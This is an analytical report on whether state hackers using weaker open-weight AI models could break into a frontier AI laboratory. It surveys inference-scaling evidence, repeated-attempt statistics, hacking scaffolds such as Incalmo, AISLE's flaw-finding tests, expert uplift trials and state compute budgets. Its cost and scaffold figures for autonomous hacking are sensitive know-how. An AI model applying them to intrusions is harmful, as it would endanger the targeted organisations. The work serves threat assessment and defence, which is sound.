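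Experiments outside hacking suggest that repeated attempts help much more when the answers can be checked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave models repeated attempts at problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The attempts after the first raised scores by 25 percentage points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only nine when it didn't. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a mixture of tasks and found that the difficulty of recognising the good run limited the gains from repetition.

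Where checking is automatic, a weaker model can catch up by making more attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) measured the share of problems that each model solved at least once in k attempts. When this share was plotted against k on a logarithmic scale, the curves for models in the same family had much the same shape but were shifted sideways. A weaker model could therefore match a stronger one in its family by making a roughly fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts. The study used short problems and 2024 models, and the result held within a family, so it may not hold for a Chinese open-weight model matching an American closed one on a 20-hour attack.

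McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested something closer to that. They compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, using the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the share of questions solved on Humanity's Last Exam by 19 points. It raised the share by only three to six points on two programming benchmarks and one of research-level mathematics, where the model works step by step in a computer environment as a hacker would. Older models gained more from splitting than newer ones, which slightly favours the weaker side.

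### What longer runs have bought

Until late 2025, extra tokens did little to help models with hacking tasks, because the models lost track of what they were doing and stopped making progress. That changed with the models of November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with Irregular from March 2026, in which each organisation ran part of its private test suite on models from November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, in each of which the model acts and reads the result. Raising AISI's budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about a further 8 per cent of its tasks. These were only a few tasks, but they were among the harder ones, and a tester with a lower limit would have concluded that the models couldn't solve them. The average run cost about $10,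 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, a gain of between five and six points per doubling. At that rate, the next five points or so would take another 50 million tokens, and the five after that another 100 million. A rich attacker can therefore keep raising its success rate by spending more, but with a smaller gain per dollar.

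Older models gained less from extra tokens. AISI's curves for models from before November 2025 flattened earlier than those for newer ones, though AISI could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger set of ten models from April 2025 to April 2026, tested on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, but newer models generally gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. The rank correlation between release date and this gain was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one.

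This matters for the fifth premise, that the laboratory cannot stay ahead by adding the same inputs. If both sides multiply their compute budgets by the same factor, the gap grows. AISI measures progress by time horizon, here the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Among models of the past year, the time horizon at the frontier rose about 60 per cent faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. So a state team that relies on compute has to use more of it than the laboratory does.

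*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gives the best case for using more computation to get results from a cheap model. The paper reports three runs per model on Cybench, a public set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, with a spending limit per challenge. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 per cent with a limit of $2.10. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, solved 76.1 per cent with a limit of $0.80 and 86.4 per cent with a limit of $2.10, so raising its limit by $1.30 closed more than half of the gap. By the paper's accounting, the first 30 or so solutions cost about $1 each and the next four about $4.60 each. Flash also took an average of 145 actions per challenge, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, which would matter on a monitored network.

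The same study's comparison with newer closed models means little, because Claude Fable 5 refused every challenge and GPT-5.6 Sol refused nine in ten. Its defensive tests are more useful. When Kassianik and colleagues had models investigate a recorded break-in from its logs, doubling V4 Flash's token budget raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent. Extra tokens seem to help people looking for a way in more than people working out what an intruder did. However, a laboratory that searches its own code for flaws is doing the same kind of work as an attacker, so it should benefit from extra tokens in the same way.

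On AISI's hacking tasks and the software tasks of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, the tokens used by the cheapest successful run grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, or slightly more slowly. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A billion tokens cost about $850 at Opus's price, so a week of an expert's work might cost a few thousand dollars, if the model can do it.

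### How many tokens replace a newer model

AISI's time horizons allow a rough estimate of how many more tokens an older model needs to match a newer one. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's horizon grew sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The frontier's horizon grew from about two hours to 14. If the horizon grows smoothly between the two measurements, the older model needs about 6.3 times the tokens, or 16 million, to match the frontier's horizon at 2.5 million, which is within the range AISI tested.

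To match the frontier's 14 hours, the older model would need about 400 million tokens if its horizon kept growing at the same rate. That is eight times the 50 million at which it reached four hours. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, because AISI didn't test the older model with that many tokens and the longest task in the suite takes only 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Older models tend to level off sooner, so eight times is more likely to be too low than too high.

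AISI estimated in February 2026 that horizons at 2.5 million tokens had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a threefold difference in horizon is a little over seven months of progress, which is at the upper end of the published lag for open-weight models. By the same calculation, making up a four-month lag would take about 2.7 times the tokens. Given the ratio between the two models' prices, using six to eight times as many tokens with GLM-5.2 as with Opus would cost three to four and a half times as much.

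Other evidence gives different multiples, and the reason they differ is more informative than the numbers. McFadyen and colleagues measured which tasks a model can solve separately from how many tokens it uses to solve them. On capture-the-flag tasks within a model's reach, their regression implies that the newest models used about a quarter as many output tokens (the ones a model writes) as the oldest models, which were a year older. An older model therefore needs only modestly more computation for tasks it can already solve. But the newer models could also solve many more tasks, most of them hard, and the regression can't be used to estimate how many tokens an older model would need for those because it never solved them reliably.

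Both effects appear in The Last Ones, a 32-step attack. AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.6 on the same number of tokens, up to step 11. On average, it got no further with the rest of its 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 and finished the attack in three of ten runs. A later version finished it in six.

McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed AISI's runs of five models on this range and found three still improving at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seemed to have hit the limit of its ability. More computation may never let Sonnet 4.5 match its successors. GLM-5.2 needs no extra computation up to step 11, but perhaps no amount would be enough after that, so an average would not describe either part of the attack.

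Work on other kinds of task supports the same conclusion. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models trained with different amounts of compute. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the larger ones reached with 111,300, about 14 times as many. (The article gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.) Past a certain budget, more tokens brought no further gain. In a comparison of two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming benchmark, while the smaller gained as much or more on some easier benchmarks.

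### When the next run fails too

Repeated runs raise a weak model's chance of success only if p, the chance that a single run succeeds, is above zero. It can be zero because the model never thinks of the approach that would work. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines AI systems whose task was to improve other AI models by further training. Some used two to nine times as many tokens as the basic version, and the extra tokens improved results on easier benchmarks. On a harder one, the systems used them to refine their initial plan and didn't find a better plan. If hacking works the same way, more tokens won't help a stalled model unless someone or something gives it a different approach.

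The runs may also not be independent. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of success per run against half of its targets and no chance against the rest. Its average success rate is 10 per cent, and with p = 10 per cent the formula gives an 88 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 runs. The true chance for a target picked at random is 49 per cent, because on half of the targets every run fails for the same reason.

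*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why average success across many problems rises so slowly with repeated attempts. If a model has a chance p above zero of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. The average over many problems improves much more slowly, because the problems that remain unsolved are increasingly those where p is tiny. A state team attacking one laboratory has a single target, and it can learn little from the average about whether p is tiny for that target.

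A team can still learn from failed attempts. In the example above, a team that has failed 20 times should put the chance that its target is breakable at about 1 per cent and stop trying.

Switching to a different model works better than running the same one again. A small test on a security blog, *deepseek v4 thinks different*, ran models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 approached them differently, and the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7 when the better of their two results was counted in each case. The pair had twice the tokens, and ten cases are very few. But AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite, so a stronger model can fail tasks that a weaker one solves. A team that can run every open-weight model at once should get more from 67 runs spread over five models than from 67 runs of the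 best one.

Testers' reports of zero successes need careful reading for the same reason. If a model fails all of ten runs, solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 shows that, with 95 per cent confidence, the result rules out only values of p above 26 per cent. A model with a 20 per cent chance of success would fail ten times in a row about one time in nine. To rule out p above 1 per cent, the level of the weak model in the table, a tester needs 299 straight failures, which at GLM-5.2's price would cost almost $14,000 for a single model on a single range. If GPT-5.6 Sol had about ten attempts at Zero Energy, its record is consistent with no chance of success, but also with a chance that a patient attacker could easily exploit.

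Kimi K3's one success in ten runs on The Last Ones is hardly more precise. Taken at face value, it means that Kimi K3 would need nine runs to have the 60 per cent chance of success that one of the best closed models has in a single run. But the 95 per cent interval for its success rate runs from 0.25 to 44.5 per cent, so the true number of runs needed could be anywhere from two to about 370. At GLM-5.2's price, 370 runs cost around $17,000. An intelligence service could easily afford that, but it is more than a criminal with RAND's OC2 budget of $10,000 could spend.

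### What a government could spend

No government publishes what its hackers spend on inference compute, so any figure has to be an estimate. If an OC4 operation spent a tenth of its $10 million budget on tokens, it could buy a little over two trillion at GLM-5.2's price, enough for about 21,700 range runs of 100 million tokens each. An OC5 operation could spend a hundred times as much and still use no more than a tenth of its budget.

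A Chinese team would also need chips, and the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If we assume that a server with eight AI chips processes 10,000 tokens a second, including the earlier text that the model has to reread at each step, then 100 servers, or 800 chips, could process that $1 million of tokens in about 25 days. The assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but even 8,000 chips would be within reach of a government whose companies train models like GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Export controls probably hurt a Chinese hacking team most by slowing the training of the model it uses, which widens the gap the team has to make up for.

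The supply of chips would start to limit a state team if the laboratory spent heavily on its own defence. Suppose the laboratory used $100 million of computation, at Opus's price, to search its own systems for flaws. A state team with a model seven months behind, needing six to eight times the tokens to do equally well, would have to run roughly 19,000 to 24,000 chips for a year. A large country could probably find that many, but only by taking them from companies that want them for training. The state team might not need to match the laboratory's effort, depending on how many flaws the laboratory's search leaves behind.

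Without such a contest, a team runs out of skilled people before it runs out of chips. At an hour's review per run, the 21,700 runs would occupy about 11 of the operation's 100 people for a year. With V4-Pro, $1 million would buy 840,000 runs, which would take 420 people a year to review. A team can avoid this review by building an automatic check, such as a working copy of the laboratory's software on which an exploit either succeeds or fails. But building a faithful copy of systems the team has never seen takes intelligence work and experienced engineers, and more tokens can't replace knowledge of what the laboratory runs.

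## Better scaffolds and further training for a weaker model

Extra tokens do little to help a model that keeps making the same mistake. A state team can also improve the software around its model or train the model further, and both cost far less than building a new model.

The simplest scaffold only runs the model's commands and returns the results. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes how the models of late 2025 wrote good individual commands but lost track of the network, drifted from their plans and struggled to recover from dead ends. Better scaffolds make up for these weaknesses by adding memory, checks and planning.

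Further training changes the model's weights and can teach a skill that surrounding software can't supply. But the team has to repeat the training for every new model, while a scaffold usually moves to the next model with little work.

### What $36 of computing bought

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton University, measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking system with eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip (eight H100-hours), which cost less than $36. The system started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a 2024 open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a scaffold that New York University (NYU) researchers had built for capture-the-flag challenges. It had to improve itself, with no help from people or a stronger model.

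The researchers compared five kinds of improvement. Two use more computation, by repeating an attempt or by allowing more steps in each one. Two change the scaffold, by having the model either rewrite its own instructions after each failure or redesign the workflow and keep the version that does best on practice tasks. The fifth trains the model further on its own successful attempts.

The study's main test used 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, a set of puzzles from a contest for high-school students. The original system solved 58 per cent of them in one attempt. Within the budget, the best improvement raised that to a little over 81 per cent, a relative gain of more than 40 per cent. An analysis of failed tasks shows where the gains came from, although it doesn't hold every method to the same budget.

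| Improvement | Comparison | Unsolved tasks out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | 1 attempt, then 10 | 15.1 → 7.0 |
| Rewritten instructions | 1 attempt, then 10 | 16.2 → 6.7 |
| More steps per attempt | 10 steps, then 30 | 18.7 → 15.1 |
| Redesigned workflow | Original, then second redesign | 16.2 → 13.2 |
| Training on its own successes | Original, then 5 passes over the data | 16.2 → 16.8 |

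Wei and colleagues rate rewritten instructions as the most dangerous method, but after ten attempts its lead over plain repetition was less than one task out of 36. Most of the headline gain therefore comes from repeated attempts, which a live target may not allow. If the target locks accounts or blocks an address after a failure, the attacker gets one attempt, and only improvements made beforehand help. One of these, the redesigned workflow, raised the share of tasks solved in one attempt from 55 to 63 per cent.

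The evidence on further training is mixed. The researchers report that five training passes over 33 successful attempts improved the model's results on the test tasks, but their count of failures shows no improvement. With ten passes, the model got stuck repeating itself on twice as many tasks. A model that trains only on its own successes mostly practises what it can already do. A government could train a model on its own past exploits, so this experiment is a poor guide to what a government could achieve.

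The same system did much worse on harder tests. In an average attempt, it solved two or three of the 40 professional-level tasks in Cybench and five to seven of the 200 in NYU's set. Tripling the number of steps added less than one task on Cybench and less than two on the NYU set. Wei and colleagues used only the school-level puzzles to test rewriting, redesign and training. A state team would spend far more than $36 and use skilled people, so Wei and colleagues' result is a minimum for what these methods can achieve. But the large gains came on tasks that the model could already solve more than half the time.

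Scores have since risen far more with newer models. According to Irregular, the best score on Cybench rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, the success rate rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60 per cent a few months later. Irregular credits better reasoning, training data and scaffolds together, and it is unclear from its figures how much each contributed.

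*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* tests ten models from seven providers on all 200 NYU challenges. Scores depended mainly on the tools in the environment, which included more than 100 ready-made security programs, and on the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest.

### One model, with and without a scaffold

Measuring the scaffold's contribution requires an experiment that keeps the model fixed. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) ran one at Carnegie Mellon University with a co-author from Anthropic. They built 40 simulated company networks, each with 22 to 50 machines, and placed known flaws and careless settings in them. A system succeeded on a network if it captured at least one valuable file or machine in any of five attempts, each lasting up to 75 minutes.

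Claude Sonnet 4, with a command line and a prompt that an expert helped write, succeeded on three networks. With the Incalmo scaffold, the same model succeeded on 37, 28 of them in all five attempts. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost $15 or less.

With Incalmo, the model chooses among five broad tasks, which specialised programs carry out using a library of known exploits. Other parts of the scaffold track the current state of the network and suggest where to go next. Singer and colleagues changed the model and removed parts of the scaffold to see which mattered.

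| Set-up | Networks with at least one capture |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, plain | 3 of 40 |
| Sonnet 4 with Incalmo | 37 of 40 |
| Ten different models with Incalmo | 6 to 9 of 10 each |
| Larger models, plain | 2 of 10 between them |
| Smaller models with Incalmo | 9 of 10 between them |
| Incalmo without the five broad tasks | 0 of 10 with any model |
| Incalmo with a language model in place of every specialised program | 0 of 3 |

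In this experiment the scaffold mattered far more than the model, and weaker scaffolded models clearly beat stronger plain ones. The last two rows show that much of the improvement came from human expertise that the researchers had already written into ordinary software, so the model only had to plan. Software alone was not enough either. Caldera, an established tool with more than 1,000 programmed actions and no language model, also made little progress on the ten networks where the researchers tried it.

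The test favoured the scaffold in several ways. The team that designed the networks also supplied the exploit library, which covered flaws the team had planted. No one was defending the networks, a limitation Anthropic notes in its own account of the work. Each of the 37 successes required only one capture, and Incalmo captured everything on just nine networks. All ten models were closed, so the experiment does not show how well the scaffold works with an open-weight model. The model still made some difference, since Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better with Incalmo than a smaller Claude model did.

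The exploit library is the encouraging part for a state team, because intelligence services already have their own. A weak model with access to one may move through a network as well as a strong model. Such a library helps less with breaking into a laboratory that has fixed its known flaws. Unless the library already includes a zero-day for something the laboratory runs, the team has to find one.

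### AISLE and the flaws that Mythos Preview found

The argument that weak models can also find new flaws rests heavily on tests by AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it presented old flaws the model had discovered. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, gave some of the same code to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort concluded that the system around the model is the hard part to copy. Some press coverage went further, such as The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

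But Fort gave each model the faulty function, some explanation of where the function's data came from, and in some tests a hint about what to look for. Mythos Preview had started from the whole program. Fort calls his results an upper bound on what the small models would achieve in a search without help. His tests also used single queries with no tools, which probably understates what the models can do.

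The eight models' results differed on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem, a second model got part of the way, and another declared the code secure. Yet GPT-OSS-120b had failed an easier exercise on a few lines of Java code. Fort takes this as evidence that hacking ability is uneven and no single model is best at every hacking task.

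A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported the FreeBSD flaw in code where the maintainers had already fixed it. Fort repeated the test with seven models, and they raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Spotting the flaw in all eight cases is therefore weaker evidence of skill, since a model that calls all code faulty would do the same.

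False alarms matter most when a model searches a large program. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a real flaw, and a model flags every faulty function and 68 per cent of the sound ones, the rate in Fort's retest. It would raise about 680 false alarms for one real flaw. The retest used repaired code that closely resembles the faulty version, which is an unusually hard case, so the rate across a whole program should be much lower. But even a 5 per cent rate would mean 50 false alarms for each real flaw.

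Fort argues that a good scaffold narrows the search to the right function and then discards the false alarms, so giving the model that function is a fair test. This assumes the scaffold can find that function. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* explains that Fort's models had very detailed context, which a real search has to produce for itself. A critic in the discussion of that essay cites an experiment by Semgrep, a maker of code-scanning software, in which even frontier models missed the flaws without hints. The same critic says that AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with small models, but not the OpenBSD one.

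AISLE's record on live software is better evidence for the value of scaffolds. Fort counts more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including all 12 flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. But AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so the record doesn't show that a weak model in the same scaffold would have found the flaws.

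A stronger model's advantage looks smaller in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found Mythos Preview clearly ahead at building exploits, but could not tell how far ahead it was at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, used Mythos Preview and got one minor flaw and four false alarms. Their earlier AI tools seem to have left little to find. A smaller gap in finding flaws would help a state team with a weaker model and a good scaffold, but such a team would also find few openings in a program that has already been searched well.

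Fort's evidence is weakest on exploit building. The small models reasoned sensibly about whether the FreeBSD flaw was exploitable, but none arrived at the method Mythos Preview had used to get round a tight limit on space. Several proposed alternatives, which Fort did not test. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes Mythos Preview's exploit building as a step change and stresses that the model can combine partial exploits into a complete attack. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 also found their widest gap in exploit building.

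The two abilities also reinforce each other. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it can build an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. A weaker model needs its scaffold to supply that proof.

### Several models at once

A scaffold can also combine models that fail in different places. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 together matched Claude Opus 4.7 in a ten-scenario test. Lebovic ran the two models separately and pooled their results. DeepSeek's model was the weaker of the two, so it helped only by succeeding where GLM 5.1 did poorly. A full run of DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $3.57, against $129.24 for Opus.

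Ten scenarios are too few to show that the two sides are equal. If one system solves 80 per cent of such scenarios on average and another 60 per cent, the weaker one will match or beat the stronger one in more than a fifth of ten-scenario tests. Lebovic also did not pair Opus with a second closed model, though a laboratory could easily do so. So the test doesn't show how much pooling narrows the gap between models.

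Claims that Kimi K3 helped someone find flaws in Redis, a widely used database program, are even weaker. They are unverified and shouldn't count as evidence for either side without a first-hand account that identifies the flaws, shows that Redis's developers confirmed them and explains how much of the search people did.

### How long the advantage lasts

The main objection to relying on scaffolds is that they mostly supply what the next model can do without them. Wei and colleagues' redesigned workflow eliminated one kind of failure, answers in a format that the software couldn't read. This helped a 2024 model, but a much better model needs it less. Incalmo has probably lost some of its advantage for the same reason. In 2025 plain models made almost no progress on networks of a few dozen machines. By April 2026 Mythos Preview was finishing AISI's 20-machine network with a general-purpose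 scaffold.

The objection is weaker against a state team, which keeps updating its scaffold. When a better open-weight model comes out, the team can put it in the existing scaffold and drop whatever the new model no longer needs. Security companies already work this way. Eric Doerr of Tenable told CyberScoop that the company runs each new model through its own scaffold, Hexa, as one of the first steps in assessing it. A better model is least likely to replace information it could not have learned in training, such as unpublished exploits or a map of the target's network.

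However, the laboratory can do the same. Fort describes the scaffold that Anthropic used with Mythos Preview as very close to the ones that AISLE and others had built. CrowdStrike's *Beyond the Model* describes a similar system for defenders and reports that how the company applied a frontier model mattered more than the model itself. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the system, but the system does show that defenders can build good scaffolds too.

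If both sides have the same scaffold, its effect on the gap between their models depends on how hard the target is. Suppose the scaffold multiplies any model's odds of success by ten.

| Target | Weaker model, plain → scaffolded | Stronger model, plain → scaffolded | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 15% → 64% | 45% → 89% | 30 → 25 |
| Very hard | 0.1% → 1% | 1% → 9% | 0.9 → 8 |

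On the moderate target, help brings both models close to certain success, so the gap between them shrinks. A scaffold that multiplied the odds by 100 would cut the gap to four percentage points. On the very hard target, the same help widens the gap, because the stronger model was closer to succeeding. Incalmo's results look like the moderate case, since its networks had known flaws and no defenders, and all ten models ended up with between six and nine of the ten networks. A laboratory that protects its weights with several well-built layers of security is closer to the very hard case.

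### Booz Allen's index and the whole system

The consulting firm Booz Allen makes the strongest claim for scaffolds in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which tested nine American and nine Chinese models as unaided attackers on a realistic company network. Its Cyber Weapon Index averages two scores, one for finding flaws in programs without their source code and one for how far the model gets through an intrusion, from first scan to control of the network. The scores come from the network's logs, not the models' own reports. Seventeen of the 18 models got into the network, but only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the whole attack. It scored 74 and 86, for an index of 80.

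Booz Allen then gave the 15th-ranked model a scaffold, and the model matched the leader, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The firm concluded that the "real unit of cyber risk" is increasingly the full system of model, scaffold, tools and autonomy.

That is a sensible way to measure a threat, and the Incalmo experiment supports it. A government that judged a foreign team only by its model's score without scaffolding would underestimate the team. But the match doesn't show that the gap between the models has gone, because the leading model could already finish the attack, and it was compared without a scaffold against a weaker model that had one.

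Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in its findings. It released the report (Booz Allen, 2026) on 2 September together with Guile, a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers, which buyers are more likely to want if cheap software can turn almost any model into a serious threat. AISLE and CrowdStrike have a similar interest, since each sells the system around a model rather than the model itself. Singer and colleagues had no such product, and their result is still the best evidence that a scaffold can outweigh a difference between models. They showed it on networks with known flaws, using exploits that skilled people had collected beforehand.

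## What expert hackers gain from AI and what they add to it

Singer and colleagues built human skill into their scaffold before any attack began. A state team can also have skilled people direct the model while it works, and the claim's second premise depends on these people improving a weaker model's results. Uplift measures how much better a person does with AI than without it. Human contribution measures how much better an AI system does with a skilled person directing it than alone. If an expert solves six of ten problems unaided, a model solves five alone and they solve eight together, the uplift is two problems and the human contribution is three.

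An expert who is much better than the model can gain nothing from it and still add a great deal to what it could do alone. So a finding that AI barely helps experts isn't evidence against the claim that elite state hackers can make up for a weaker model. To do that, they need to add a lot to a weak model, and few researchers have measured how much experts add.

How large it has to be depends on the laboratory. If the laboratory runs its stronger model unattended, the state's experts have to add as much as the model gap. If the laboratory has experts too, the sum changes:

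gap between the teams = gap between the models alone − (contribution to the weaker model − contribution to the stronger model)

Suppose the weaker model alone solves 20 of 100 tasks and the stronger one 50. If experts help the weaker model solve 25 more tasks and the stronger one 10 more, the totals are 45 and 60, and the gap halves from 30 to 15. Experts therefore narrow the gap only if they add more to the weaker model's total than to the stronger one's.

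### What AI adds at different levels of skill

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of AI help with hacking, which AISI commissioned from RAND and which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three complete attack chains on practice systems. Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among participants with a technical background. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster.

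Most of these differences were not statistically significant. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 40 of them, and chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 22 points between groups that size. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Half of those using AI also met refusals, which would be much less of a problem for a team running its own copy of an open-weight model. The trial included no elite operators because AISI was studying less skilled attackers.

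Newer models surpassed that result within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung. In at least one case, a model built on progress that another had left on the target, so the reported times and costs are a little too low.

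The models were newer than those in the trial, and they now acted on the target themselves, whereas the trial's participants had relayed messages between a chatbot and a computer. On these challenges, human contribution had dropped almost to zero, and a novice with the software could do as well as a professional. These results are little evidence about tasks the model can't finish, where an expert might still help.

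Reverse engineering is closer to an elite team's daily work. EURECOM, a French research institute, summarises an experiment its researchers ran with colleagues from Arizona State University and the University of Padua and published at the 2026 NDSS security conference. In it, 24 novices and 24 self-described experts each analysed one program with an AI assistant and another without. The assistant could summarise functions, rename variables, look for flaws and answer questions.

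With an AI assistant, novices understood programs about 98 per cent faster, which brought them up to the experts' speed. The experts showed no significant gain. They recognised standard algorithms two to three times faster, but spent the time they saved on the unfamiliar parts. In about 20 per cent of sessions, the assistant gave people false leads, such as a flaw that did not exist, and they then took up to twice as long. Experts were among those worst affected by the flaw-finding feature.

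That assistant mostly answered questions about pieces of code. Agents that can run a program and test their own guesses should mislead people less, but the experiment shows that expertise does little to protect people from mistakes an AI states confidently.

Such trials are becoming harder to run with experts. METR found that experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that it was probably missing the most active AI users, because more developers expected large gains from AI and declined to take part on its terms. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A trial that loses the people who expect the most from AI will probably understate what the best-adapted experts gain.

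Companies' own figures lean the other way. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher surveyed would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, an uplift of about 1.7 times. OpenAI sells these agents, and its staff do AI research, not hacking, so this is at best weak evidence about hackers.

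In the same report, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, a hundred operators would use $60 million of AI in 250 days, six times the whole budget of an OC4 operation. If DeepSeek V4-Pro cut costs by the same proportion for this work as it did on AISI's ranges, the bill would be under $1 million. Cheap open-weight models may matter to a mid-sized state team for the savings alone.

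### Levelling skill or multiplying it

If AI mainly narrows skill gaps, it helps criminals and a state's weaker recruits most and elite teams little, but if it mainly multiplies skill, elite teams gain most. NeuroGrid, a November 2025 contest hosted by Hack The Box, which sells hacking practice and training, seems to support both readings. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents under human supervision attempted at least one of the same 36 challenges over 72 hours.

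| Comparison | Human-only teams | AI-assisted teams |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at least one challenge | 46% | 73% |
| Solve rate, all teams | 1 | 3.2 times as high |
| Solve rate, top 5% of teams | 16% | 27% (1.69 times as high) |
| Best team | 36 of 36 | 32 of 36 |

Speed shows a widening gap between elite and weaker teams, whereas the shrinking advantage looks like levelling. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that elite AI-assisted teams finished challenges 312 per cent faster than their human-only counterparts, while weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable human teams. Hack The Box blamed unproductive loops that the weaker teams failed to break.

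Both patterns could hold at once. A strong team can already solve most of what it attempts, so AI mainly saves it time, while a weaker team either solves things it couldn't have solved before or gets lost. Saving time matters less to state operators than to criminals, since an OC5 operation has years to work. Working four times as fast lets a team try more routes into a laboratory, but it doesn't let the team use a route beyond its ability.

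The contest is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because teams chose whether to use AI. Those that set up an agent were probably keener than the average entrant. If the 3.2 figure compares average solve rates per team, adjusting for the share of teams that solved anything reduces it to about two (3.2 × 46 ÷ 73).

The "elite" label is also generous. The typical human team in the top 5 per cent (six of 120 teams) solved only about six of the 36 challenges, or 16 per cent. State operators would have little in common with such a team.

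A human-only team came first, but this is weak evidence that people did better, because there were eight times as many human-only teams as AI-assisted ones. Had the two groups been equally good, the best team would still have been human-only almost nine times in ten. Stronger evidence in people's favour is that at least one human-only team solved three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved.

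By 2026 most of the strongest hacking teams had adopted AI agents. In that year's main Hack The Box contest for companies, 17 of the top 25 teams had one, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). The top 100 included 33 such teams, so the share falls from 68 per cent in the top 25 to 21 per cent in the next 75. Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused the high rankings, and good teams may simply adopt new tools sooner. Either way, it would be unusual for an elite state team not to use AI in its daily work by now.

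### Putting a person beside the model

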